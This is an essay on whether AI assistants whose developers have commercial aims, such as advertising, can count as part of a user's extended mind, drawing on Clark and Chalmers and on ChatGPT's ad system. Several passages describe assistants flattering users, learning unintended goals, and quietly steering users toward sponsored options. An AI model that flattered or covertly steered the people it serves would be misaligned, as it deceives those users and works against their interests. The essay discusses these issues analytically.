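# AI assistants that serve their developer's objectives: can they be part of the user's mind?

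## What it takes for something outside the head to be part of a mind

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind when they play the right role in that person's thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the thesis its standard form in *The extended mind* (1998). They argued that a notebook can hold a man's beliefs much as a woman's brain holds hers, and that the skull has no special importance as a boundary.

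Philosophers have since applied the thesis to artificial intelligence, particularly to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer questions, give advice and draft text in conversation. The companies that build and run these assistants can have aims that differ from what serves the person who thinks with them. Whether such an assistant could still be part of that person's mind depends first on what it takes for anything outside the head to be part of a mind.

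### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers imagine a person at a computer who has to judge whether shapes on the screen would fit into sockets. She can rotate each shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. In the future, she might also have a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer does. Clark and Chalmers expect most readers to count the implant's work as part of her thinking. With the button, the same computation is split between her and the computer. The only reason they see to treat this case differently is that part of the computation happens outside her head, and whether that matters is the question in dispute. Tetris players already choose between imagining a rotation and pressing a button. Clark and Chalmers cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that a 90-degree rotation takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head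 and about 300 with the button, and that players often rotate a block to find out whether it fits.

Clark and Chalmers draw from such cases a rule that philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this rule, a part of the world belongs to a person's cognitive process if, while she works on some task, it functions as a process that we "would have no hesitation in recognizing as part of the cognitive process" had it happened inside her skull. The rule concerns what the process does for the thinker and leaves open what it is made of.

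A critic could grant all this about processing and still hold that beliefs and desires are inside the skull. Clark and Chalmers answer with a story about two people. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because the belief was stored in her memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He too hears of the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the notebook entry does for him what the stored memory does for Inga.

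Clark and Chalmers base their argument on how we explain action. We explain Inga's walk by her wish to see the exhibition and her standing belief about the address. We could explain Otto's walk by his wish to see it, his belief that the address is in the notebook, and what the notebook contains, but then we would have to add the notebook to our explanation of nearly everything he does. They call this "one step too many". They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. If beliefs explain action, the two men have different beliefs, even though they now differ only in what is written in their notebooks.

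Several differences between Otto and Inga remain, but Clark and Chalmers think they are all shallow. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps, and nobody thinks her beliefs lapse at night. Otto has to read his entries, which feels different from remembering, but they see no reason why that feeling should settle whether he already had the belief.

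This does not turn every object within reach into a piece of somebody's mind. Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one, which the later literature knows as the trust-and-glue conditions:

1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life: where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. The information in it is directly available to him, without difficulty.
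3. When he retrieves information from it, he automatically endorses it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They regard the first three as crucial and the fourth as arguable, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. In a later list, which Adams and Aizawa reproduce in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* (2010), Clark omits the fourth condition and makes the third more explicit: what the resource delivers "should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny". Clark contrasts this with the opinions of other people.

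The conditions can be met to different degrees. A diary that its owner often forgets to consult is less clearly part of the owner's mind than Otto's notebook is of his. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of them, unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. They were more open to counting other people, and saw no reason in principle why one partner in a very interdependent couple could not hold some of the other's beliefs. They also suggested that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might store a regular guest's beliefs about his favourite meals.

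### Parts, causes and supports

The thesis is a claim about constitution, which means being part of a mind rather than merely causing changes in it. Coffee changes how a person thinks but isn't part of her mind. Shopping lists, street signs and well-arranged kitchens fall somewhere between coffee and the brain. Philosophers call such external structures scaffolding when they change the cognitive demands of a task, whether or not they are part of anyone's mind. So a reader can accept that Otto depends heavily on his notebook and still hold that it only supports a mind that ends at his skin. If Clark and Chalmers are right, altering Otto's notebook would alter his memory. They point out that interfering with someone's surroundings may then sometimes matter morally in the way that interfering with the person does.

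Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, persistent critics of the thesis, think that its defenders commit a "coupling-constitution fallacy" by observing that a person interacts closely with an object and concluding that the object is part of the person's cognitive apparatus. They illustrate the mistake with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves act on muscles at the junction between them, but they are not part of the muscles. In Adams and Aizawa's view, a process is cognitive because of its own nature, and they propose that cognition must involve non-derived content, that is, representations whose meaning does not come from convention. Ink in a notebook has meaning only by convention. Clark replies, as quoted by Aizawa (2010) in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2*, that it hardly makes sense to call a single part "cognitive", since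 a neuron is not cognitive by itself either. On this view, the notebook qualifies because of its role in a system that thinks, and close coupling matters because it puts the notebook in that role. Aizawa answers that he and Adams had framed the point in terms of processes as early as 2001, and asks whether it is really unintelligible to call the left hemisphere of the brain cognitive.

This dispute is unresolved. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the thesis against both the charge of fallacy and the demand for a criterion of the cognitive. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, but they think the charge obscures the good question of when cognition spreads across a tightly coupled system and when it stays in one part of it. They answer that, for cognition to spread, the system as a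 whole must take responsibility for what it means. Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is also dated. They supported their view by observing that brains can process language and that personal computers, mobile phones and DVD players cannot. Language models now do much of this, although it doesn't follow that they do it the way brains do or that their words have underived content. Anyone who finds Adams and Aizawa convincing will say that no assistant is part of a mind, whatever its developer's aims. Those aims become a separate issue only for people who accept that the notebook can be part of a mind.

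### AI systems as extensions

In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold applied the thesis to AI when most work on AI ethics treated people and machines as separate. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, physical or virtual, whose coupling with a person enables or improves that person's cognition, such that "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when the element is absent. The words "or more than" allow for atrophy: a person who has relied on the extender for years may do worse without it than she did before she had it. An AI extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, Vold and Hernández-Orallo consider what such tools would mean for people with certain cognitive conditions.

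Losing an ability when a resource is removed shows that a person depended on it, though, and people can depend on things that merely support their minds. Hernández-Orallo and Vold count the sun as an extender for someone who finds her way by it, but few would call the sun a part of her mind. Their account therefore depends on what "coupling" means. They follow Clark and Chalmers in requiring that the resource be constant, highly accessible and reliable. They also require the person to take part in the work, an issue that didn't come up with the notebook. A person who hands a whole novel to a translation program and collects the result has outsourced the job. Hernández-Orallo and Vold do count it as extension when someone who knows something of both languages works through the text with the program, learns where it fails and corrects it, and so may translate better than either could alone.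 They write that the program's lack of autonomy is "crucial" to that verdict, because an autonomous program would make the work a collaboration.

They also consider commercial incentives. An AI extender, unlike a notebook, can model its user and adapt to her. They warn that companies' pursuit of profit, together with people's readiness to save mental effort, may lead to designs in which the user loses control. They add that systems that monitor people to optimize some measure of enhancement could degenerate into surveillance and manipulation. They list these as risks of AI extenders but do not ask whether a system that manipulates its user would still be an extender.

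Clark returned to the subject with two colleagues in *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025). They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. They split 58 of his publications, close to a million words, into passages and stored them in an online database, each with a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. When somebody types a question, an application encodes it in the same way, finds the passages closest to it in meaning, and sends them with the question to GPT-3.5, one of OpenAI's language models. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The database corresponds to Otto's notebook, and the language model, rather than the user, corresponds to Otto. Smart and colleagues were asking whether an AI system can have an extended mind, and the user only supplies the questions.

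Smart and colleagues ran 20 questions with and without the stored passages. Without them, and with only a standard instruction to be helpful, the model did not recognise Clark's term "wideware" and misread "Who is Otto?" as a question about a Germanic name. With the passages, it got both right. It also got both right without the passages when told to impersonate Clark, so its training data must have included his work. This raised the question of whether a store can count as external memory if the model already holds the same information. Smart and colleagues conclude that it can, provided the system uses what it retrieves. Somebody who could work out 777 × 999 in her head may still do it on paper, and the paper plays the same role in her calculation even though she could manage without it. The same would hold for a person who asks an assistant for something she could have recalled. The experiment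 is slight, since they judged the answers themselves, from a single run.

The paper denies that Digital Andy is an extended system because of a second difficulty. Otto consults his notebook himself, whereas the language model in Digital Andy never starts a search; the application searches and supplies the results. According to a footnote, this is the lead author's view, and the three authors disagree about how much the point matters. Newer systems, in which the model itself decides when to search, would avoid the difficulty. This does not settle whether ChatGPT can be part of a human user's mind, but the test of who starts the search still applies. An ordinary user passes it much as Otto does, since she opens the assistant, asks, and acts on the reply.

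### A notebook and a company's product

With each question, the Digital Andy application also sent the model instructions that the questioner had not written: to answer as Clark, and to avoid mentioning that it was working from retrieved passages. These instructions have no counterpart in Otto's case. They were harmless, and the online version lets users adjust the prompt. Still, while Otto fills every role for his notebook himself, three parties were involved in each of Digital Andy's answers: the developer that had trained the model (OpenAI), the operator that had built a product on it (the authors), and the user.

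The trust-and-glue conditions do not depend on whose objectives a resource serves. The first three, constant use, easy access and automatic endorsement, describe how a person treats a resource, and a user who relies on an assistant heavily enough could meet all of them. Only the fourth, that the user endorsed the information in the past, concerns where the information came from. An assistant's new answers do not meet it, because the user has never seen them before, but Clark and Chalmers doubted this condition and Clark later left it out. Clark and Chalmers also did not require a resource to be disinterested. The waiter in their example works for a restaurant, and they did not say what happens to the guest's extended beliefs if the manager tells the waiter to promote a particular dish.

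Otto's notebook has no goals, and nobody earns money from what is in it. But a company builds and runs an AI assistant for its own reasons. When those reasons diverge from the user's, can the assistant still be part of the user's mind? Some philosophers would say that resources so open to hostile manipulation are better understood as scaffolding for the mind than as part of it. Others would say that an assistant is an agent in its own right and so is not part of anyone else.

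## Whose objectives an AI assistant serves

The worry about hostile manipulation assumes that an assistant can work against the person who thinks with it. Divergence occurs when what a system is optimized or instructed to do differs from what serves its user. A company's objective and a user's interest can favour the same answer to nearly every question and diverge on only a few. For example, a waiter who earns a bonus for selling fish still gives good advice to a guest who loves fish. The bonus can lead to worse advice only when the guest would be happier with something else.

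### Signals, dispositions and aims

Developers train a model by adjusting it towards outputs that score well on some measure, called the training signal, such as ratings from people who read its answers. Training gives the model dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways, and perhaps goals. The company that owns the model has its own aims, such as revenue, growth or a good reputation. Any one of these three things, the signal, the dispositions or the company's aims, can diverge from the user's interest while the other two do not. They are easy to confuse because the company's staff choose the signal with its aims in mind, and the signal shapes the dispositions.

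Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, which promised to keep the company's assistant, Claude, free of ads, gives the example of a user who mentions that she has trouble sleeping. Suppose the developer wants her to sleep better, but trains the model on scores from raters who prefer long, reassuring answers and never learn whether anybody slept. The training signal then diverges from her interest, even though the developer's aims do not. The model will often learn to give the long, reassuring answers that raters prefer. But if few of the rated conversations were about health, it may still give her short, useful advice.

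A model can also learn the wrong tendency from a good training signal. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end anyway. An assistant trained on sound medical advice could similarly learn to send everyone who mentions their health to a doctor, including a user whose only problem is drinking coffee after dinner. Anthropic concedes that its understanding of how the goals it sets for models translate into behaviour "is still developing".

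Suppose the signal and the model are both sound. The user gets the best advice available, with an ad for a mattress below it. The company wants her to buy the mattress whether or not she needs one, so its aims diverge from her interest, but the ad doesn't change the advice. OpenAI claims ChatGPT works this way.

A company's aims can also influence a model's answers without any change in training. Developers and operators send the model written instructions along with the user's question, as the builders of Digital Andy did. An operator that sells mattresses could include an instruction to recommend them.

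### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. It also promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers, put users' trust and experience before revenue, and not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. The first ads appeared in the United States on 9 February, for adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

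OpenAI's advertising business grew fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. In most campaigns, advertisers bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

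OpenAI chooses ads with a language model it calls the orchestrator, which runs separately from the one that writes the answers. OpenAI's engineers explained the procedure in AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*. The orchestrator summarises the conversation, looks for ads that would be valuable to the user, and only then factors in their value to advertisers. The ads then compete in an auction. Its pricing is close to second-price, meaning the winner pays roughly what the runner-up bid. A high bid can lose to an ad that OpenAI judges more relevant. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* adds that the orchestrator writes its own search queries to find candidate ads. If a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products, it may search for hiking shoes, even though she never connected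 the two. If she allows personalization, an ad for the shoes may appear days later while she is revising a work email.

So ChatGPT contains at least two systems with different objectives, and OpenAI's promise covers only the one that writes the answers. Otto would be in a similar position if the manufacturer of his notebook read his entries and slipped leaflets between the pages without changing what he wrote. He might reasonably object, but he could still use the entries as he did before.

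The arrangement is less clear when the ad can hold a conversation. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which the company began to test in September. A user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* describes an unpaid version that also speaks for the brand. OpenAI builds the agents from instructions and product data that the business supplies, and it labels these chats separately. The agents' answers openly serve the seller, but a user who has just been relying on ChatGPT has only the label to remind her that she is now talking to a seller's agent.

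OpenAI has also loosened some of its original limits on ads. In January it ruled out ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. Its engineers later told AdExchanger that their software blocks ads when a person discusses her own mental health but may allow one when she is reading about mental illness in general. OpenAI has not changed its promise about answers.

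### Anthropic, Meta and the published rules

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic made the opposite promise, that Claude's users would see no sponsored links and advertisers would not influence its answers. Anthropic argues that even ads in a separate box would give the company a reason to maximize the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be short. It also expects advertising incentives to grow once a company's revenue targets depend on advertising. OpenAI's changes to its rules on sensitive topics fit that prediction, although they aren't evidence of any effect on answers. Anthropic compares Claude to a notebook, which people can open without finding ads.

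This promise has commercial value too. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported it alongside a television commercial that mocked ads in chatbots. According to AdExchanger's *In OpenAI's Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third*, daily downloads of Claude more than tripled between January and mid-February, when they peaked at about 225,000. Anthropic has also kept the option to reconsider, and promises only to be open about its reasons if it does.

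Meta, by contrast, announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting that December. Meta can profit from what a user reveals about her interests even if the assistant's answers don't contain or favour any product. A conversation that serves her well can therefore also help Meta target her elsewhere.

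OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document describing how their models should behave, and both documents address the company's own revenue. OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, has a section called "No other objectives". As OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains, this section commits the company to optimizing responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the product that doesn't benefit the user. OpenAI also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never use system messages, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. The promise doesn't cover what other operators do with its models.

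Anthropic's counterpart is Claude's constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Claude may weigh legal, financial and reputational harm that its behaviour could cause Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight in its help and advice. The exception matters because the answer that serves the user best might embarrass Anthropic. OpenAI's commitment is mainly about what it trains for, while Anthropic's is about the dispositions it hopes will result.

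### When the company gains from the user's loss

A customer on a flat subscription pays the same however many questions she asks, and every answer uses computing power that the company has to pay for. The company therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation. It does gain if she keeps paying for a subscription she no longer needs, or if it saves money by giving her a worse answer that she can't recognise as worse. Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the amount of text it processes, so the developer earns more from them when answers are longer than necessary. Still, a customer who notices poor value can cancel, so the company's income depends on keeping her satisfied, which is not always the same as doing what is good for her.

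With advertising, the company earns money when she clicks an ad or buys something. She often gains too, for example when the shoes fit and she might not have found them otherwise. Advertising also gives a free assistant to people who would never pay for one. The company gains at her expense when she buys something she would regret on reflection, or pays more than she would have for an unadvertised product. In the sleep example, the company earns money if she buys a mattress but not if she gives up coffee in the evening. A company that charges by the click gets paid even if the purchase disappoints her, though disappointed users may learn to ignore its ads.

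Companion products, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a simulated friend, partner or character to talk to. Many charge subscriptions, as other assistants do, but their customers pay for the conversation itself, and attachment to it keeps them coming back. Someone using an assistant to fix a spreadsheet is done when the spreadsheet works, but a lonely person talking to a companion has no such stopping point. If talking to the companion gradually replaces seeing her friends, the company gains from a change that harms her. For someone whom the companion helps through a bad year, the same attachment may do more good than harm.

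A company can combine these arrangements, as OpenAI does by selling subscriptions, ads and access to its models. We can infer from a company's business model when it has a motive to act against its users, but we need other evidence to know whether it acts on that motive.

### What outsiders cannot check

Companies mostly keep their training signals private, so a user who receives a recommendation sees neither the ratings used to train the model nor all the instructions that came with her question. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that users cannot audit whether OpenAI has tilted answers towards a product, because they have no access to the training data or to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its job. Researchers can look for suspicious patterns across many answers. But to measure a tilt exactly, they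 would need to know how the same model would have answered if its developer had trained it without the commercial aim, and only the developer could build that model.

A company could fully keep its promise about ads and still let revenue influence its assistant's answers. Suppose it tests two versions of a model on its users and keeps the one that more of them return to. Over many such choices, the model's answers would drift towards whatever brings people back, even though no advertiser influenced either version and nobody trained the model to sell anything. OpenAI denies optimizing for time spent, and there is no public evidence that it chooses models this way, but outsiders could not tell if it did. In its description of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledges that some of the commitments concern training intent and go beyond what anyone can measure directly in a model's behaviour.

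The evidence that companies offer doesn't close this gap. OpenAI reported in March that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but people who failed to notice a bias would go on trusting ChatGPT. Published rules can also be incomplete. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers an earlier version, one participant relayed an OpenAI researcher's assurance that the public document was complete. Another replied that OpenAI should say so officially, which would make it harder to go back on later. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recalls the trust pledges that Facebook and Google made before their troubles with regulators and courts, and expects OpenAI's to be tested when its target of $2.5 billion in advertising revenue gets harder to reach. None of this shows that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers, but a user who relies on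 their independence is mostly relying on the company's word.

### Commercial aims, approval and policy

An assistant's objectives can diverge from its user's for commercial reasons, as when a company earns more if the assistant steers the user towards a purchase, a longer conversation or a renewed subscription. They can also diverge when a developer trains a model on what people like at the time they read it, since people can like answers that they would reject on informed reflection. This can happen even if the company only wants satisfied users.

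Policy is the remaining source of divergence from the user's wishes. Developers and operators set rules that override the user's requests, and they don't always tell the user about them. Many of these rules protect other people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society. On that view, some divergence is right. An assistant that refuses to help a man track his former partner's phone is not serving him, but few people would want it to help.

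The same behaviour can come from any of these sources. An assistant may praise a weak business plan because raters scored praise highly, because flattered customers renew their subscriptions, or because an operator told the model to be encouraging. The user cannot tell from the answer which of these is the cause.

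## Whether serving someone else's objective excludes a thing from a mind

If a company trains or instructs an assistant to do something other than serve its user, it is tempting to conclude that the assistant works for the company and is no part of the user's mind. One can set out the reasoning behind this thought in four steps, as an exclusion argument:

1. A part of a person's mind has the function of serving that person's cognition.
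2. An assistant has whatever function its developer selected it for.
3. Where divergence occurs, the developer selected the assistant for something other than serving the user's cognition.
4. So, where divergence occurs, the assistant is not part of the user's mind.

The argument is more plausible if it excludes from the user's mind only those tendencies of the assistant in which its objectives diverge from hers. On a strict reading, any divergence disqualifies the whole assistant. An assistant that favours one brand of mattress would then stop being part of the user's mind even when she relies on it to remember a friend's birthday, which is hard to believe.

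In an invented case, Otto's notebook is falling apart, and a printing firm offers to reprint it for free. The firm copies every entry correctly and groups the entries by subject, with museums in one list and restaurants in another. Those that pay the firm come first in each list, and Otto usually takes the first entry that suits him. In the disclosed version, a notice inside the cover explains that payments determine the order. The hidden version has no notice. The bias is harmless if the paying restaurants happen to be the ones Otto likes best, but harmful if he eats poor, expensive lunches while his favourite place is at the bottom of the list. Either version can be harmless or harmful, so there are four possible notebooks.

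### Role and beneficiary

Functionalists hold that something is a belief or a memory because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Inga's memory of the museum's address is a memory because she learned the address and it guides her when she wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers rely on the same idea in Otto's case. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls the view that a technology's causal role makes it part of someone's mind "extended functionalist". One can describe such a role completely without mentioning who profits from it.

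Suppose a restaurant puts up posters on the bus Inga takes every morning. After a month, its name comes to her first whenever she thinks about lunch, ahead of a place she likes better. The restaurant paid for this effect and chose the poster because similar ones had brought in customers, but the name still comes from Inga's own memory. Otto's list does the same job for him as her memory does for her, and it also puts the paying restaurant first. By the parity principle, if the posters don't put Inga's recall outside her mind, the payments don't put Otto's list outside his.

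A defender of the exclusion argument could answer that the restaurant influenced Inga's memory, whereas the printing firm built Otto's list. On this view, her memory still serves her even when advertisers supply some of its contents. But the defender then has to explain what a mechanism is for, and genes will make that difficult, because what helps genes spread can conflict with the interests of the person whose brain they help to build.

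Some philosophers count even harmful resources as extensions of the mind. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms (2022) distinguishes shallow scaffolding, which mainly gives people cues, from deep scaffolding, which takes over a significant share of the mental work. He argues that deep scaffolding extends cognition because inner processes and outer structures can form a single system even when they work quite differently. Deep scaffolding can still undermine its user's interests and benefit someone else. One of his examples is gambling machines that track their players. This example doesn't refute those who think that the parts of a mind must serve it, since they will deny that a gambling machine extends the gambler's mind. But Timms's account does show that a developed theory of extension doesn't need that requirement.

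The requirement is appealing partly because "serving" can mean two things. If serving a person's cognition means contributing to her thinking, then the paid list serves Otto's cognition every time he chooses a restaurant from it, and the argument cannot exclude it. If it means doing her good, the requirement excludes too much, because phobias and grudges are part of a person's mind even when they only harm her.

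Another reading is more promising. Some functionalists define a mental capacity by what it is supposed to do, whether or not it succeeds, because a failing memory is still a memory. On this view, a part of a person's mind is something that is supposed to contribute to her thinking, so whether the exclusion argument works depends on what determines an assistant's purpose.

### Functions from history and functions from current role

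Ruth Millikan gave the best-known historical account of functions in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On her account, pumping is its function because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood, while the noise contributed nothing. A heart too diseased to pump still has that function, which is why we can say that it malfunctions. Robert Cummins's earlier *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a component's function as what it contributes to whichever capacity of a larger system we want to explain, regardless of the component's history.

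These accounts give different results for Otto's notebook. Suppose the printing firm tried several arrangements of the list on earlier customers and kept the one that sent the most customers to restaurants that paid the firm. On a historical account, the function of the list's order is then to send Otto to those restaurants. But Otto wrote the addresses to guide himself, and the firm copied them because he wanted to keep using them, so their function is still to guide him. The exclusion argument would therefore exclude the order of the list from Otto's mind, but not the addresses.

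On Cummins's account, even the order has a function in Otto's thinking, because it helps explain how he chooses where to eat, and another in the firm's business, because it helps explain how the firm earns money. Neither is the notebook's one true function, since each depends on what we are trying to explain. So anyone who follows Cummins can reject the claim that the developer's selection settles what an assistant is for. This doesn't establish that the assistant is part of the user's mind, since things such as coffee also contribute to a person's capacities without being part of the mind.

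Even on Millikan's account, commercial selection need not exclude an assistant from the user's mind. Natural selection kept hearts because pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, but pumping is still the heart's function. Similarly, a company that keeps a model because its good answers retain customers has selected it for giving good answers, and the revenue is a further effect. Step 3 of the argument holds only where the company gains from something other than good answers, for example because flattery retains more customers than accuracy does.

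Users also select assistants. Someone who tries several and keeps the one that improves her work has selected it for that. Similarly, Otto keeps consulting his notebook because it has led him to the right places before. A defender of the exclusion argument would have to explain why the firm's selection determines what the notebook is for and Otto's doesn't. Perhaps the best answer is that users can select only for what they notice, so a hidden bias survives their selection even though it hasn't served them.

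An assistant's function could also come from its developer's intentions. Gabriel and colleagues hold that a system's function is, roughly, what its designers intend it to do. They define an AI assistant as an artificial agent whose function is to plan and carry out actions on the user's behalf and in line with her expectations. If a company sincerely intends its assistant to do this, a biased assistant is malfunctioning, but it can still be part of the user's mind, as a failing memory is. The exclusion argument applies only to biases that are part of the assistant's function, so it doesn't apply to biases that developers never wanted, such as those that a model picks up from careless raters.

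If actual selection counts instead, whether an assistant can be part of a mind depends on a company's test results, which outsiders cannot see. Two companies could release identical models, one chosen because it was accurate and the other because it sold more subscriptions. Users would think with both models in the same way, and we would explain the users' actions in the same way, yet only one of the models could be part of its user's mind. Someone persuaded by the story of Otto has little reason to accept this, because Clark and Chalmers built their case on how we explain action. Millikan accepted a similar result. In an example of Donald Davidson's, a chance bolt of lightning creates an exact copy of a person, and Millikan held that the copy would have no beliefs because it would have no history.

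### Disclosed and hidden bias

The payments could also affect the notebook's status by changing how Otto treats it. Automatic endorsement requires him to accept what he reads in the notebook without checking. In the disclosed version, he reads the notice. If he takes it seriously, he starts reading each list to the end or wondering why a restaurant is at the top. He still trusts the addresses, but he no longer accepts the order without checking, so the order fails the condition whether or not the paying restaurants are any good. If he disregards the notice and keeps taking the first entry, the order still meets the condition.

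In the hidden version, nothing prompts Otto to check, so he treats the order as he would the order in an honest notebook. It meets the same conditions even if he eats badly for years. Awkwardly, a firm that deceives Otto keeps its place in his mind, which it might have lost by being frank with him.

The more doubtful condition of past endorsement would help only a little, because it would exclude only restaurants that the firm had added by itself. *Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* proposes relying instead on transparency, roughly the degree to which a person can use something without attending to it. By this standard, the contents of a very efficient electronic phone book could plausibly be part of the user's mind, even though the user never wrote them. So could the firm's hidden additions, if Otto uses them smoothly.

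One could add a further condition, such as loyalty, to exclude the deceptive notebook. But it may be correct to count the notebook as part of Otto's mind, awkward as that is. If a hypnotist plants a false memory in Inga, the memory is hers, and she acts on it as she does on any other, which is largely why the interference is so serious. The deceptive notebook is disturbing for a similar reason, since Otto treats the firm's preferences as his own recollections. Philosophers who think that the notebook merely supports his mind can also object to the deception, without having to say that the firm has changed his memory.

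### Assistants as agents

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish assistants from notebooks for another reason. They argue that an assistant is not *merely* part of the user's extended mind, because it is a unified agent that can perceive and act on its environment in pursuit of a goal. In their example, a user asks for a table at a restaurant, and the assistant asks what food she likes and when she wants to eat, checks her calendar, searches the web, offers her options and fills in the booking form. They point out that an assistant, unlike a notebook, has enough autonomy to act in ways misaligned with what its user, its developer or society expects.

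The word "merely" limits what this argument can establish, since an assistant could be an agent and also part of the user's mind. Gabriel and colleagues accept that assistants can take on memory, planning and the generation of ideas, and so provide the user with "external mental modules". Clark and Chalmers allowed that one member of a close couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and people are clearly agents. Gabriel and colleagues say they designed their definition to be useful in ethical and political discussion, because they doubt that everyday use of "AI assistant" picks out a stable concept. They care about the distinction because aligning an independent agent may require something different from aligning a module of the user's own mind. That is a good reason to separate the two descriptions, but it doesn't show that nothing can satisfy both.

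Misalignment doesn't depend on autonomy either. Otto's reprinted notebook has no autonomy, yet it can steer him to bad restaurants for years. An assistant that always did what its user wanted would still be an agent, so if autonomy keeps an assistant out of a person's mind, it keeps out the faithful assistant as well as the biased one. The autonomy argument may be sound, but it doesn't support the idea that serving someone else's objective excludes a thing from a mind.

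Autonomy seems to matter more for some uses than for others. When the user asks for a restaurant table and gets a confirmed booking, she has delegated the job, much like the person who hands a whole novel to Hernández-Orallo and Vold's translation program. When she is writing a sentence and the assistant supplies a word, it is less clear that she has delegated anything. *Generative Midtended Cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a similar case in which a person supplies the word. A speaker at a conference is looking for a word to describe the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's writing, a colleague suggests "abstruse", and she adopts it because it is the word she wanted.

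Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that generative AI will produce many such exchanges. They agree with Gabriel and colleagues that the technology is more active than a notebook, and they compare it to clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements. The person and the system then both intervene purposefully in a single process. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo still treat the system's interventions as constitutive of the person's own creative process. They call this new category "midtended" cognition and place it closer to social cognition than to Otto's use of his notebook. They build the constitutive role into the definition and haven't shown that it occurs, but they offer a coherent alternative to the view that an active system must be outside the mind that uses it.

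They also give a reason for caution about transparency. A smart racket that adjusts a player's movements can leave her feeling that she is playing well, although she isn't fully aware of how it intervenes. Smooth use is therefore weak evidence that an action is entirely one's own. The same applies to words. The speaker at the conference recognised "abstruse" as the word she had been looking for, but a user whose assistant completes "Let's meet at" with the name of a restaurant that pays to be suggested may accept it only because it saves her the trouble of thinking of another.

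### The assumption of harmony

The extended mind thesis belongs to a wider movement called 4E cognition (embodied, embedded, enactive and extended), whose members hold that thinking depends closely on the body and its surroundings. In *4E cognition and the dogma of harmony* (2021), Jesper Aagaard argues that they tend to idealise relations between people and technology by presuming that everything involved cooperates. He objects that the literature leaves too little room for conflict, and his two examples are bad habits and deskilling, the loss of a skill. He does not dispute that minds extend.

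If Aagaard is right, the claim that a part of a mind must serve that mind may seem natural only because the standard examples, such as Otto's original notebook, are objects that benefit their users. A philosopher who started with a phone that its owner checks forty times a day and wishes she didn't would be less likely to require that a part of a mind benefit that mind.

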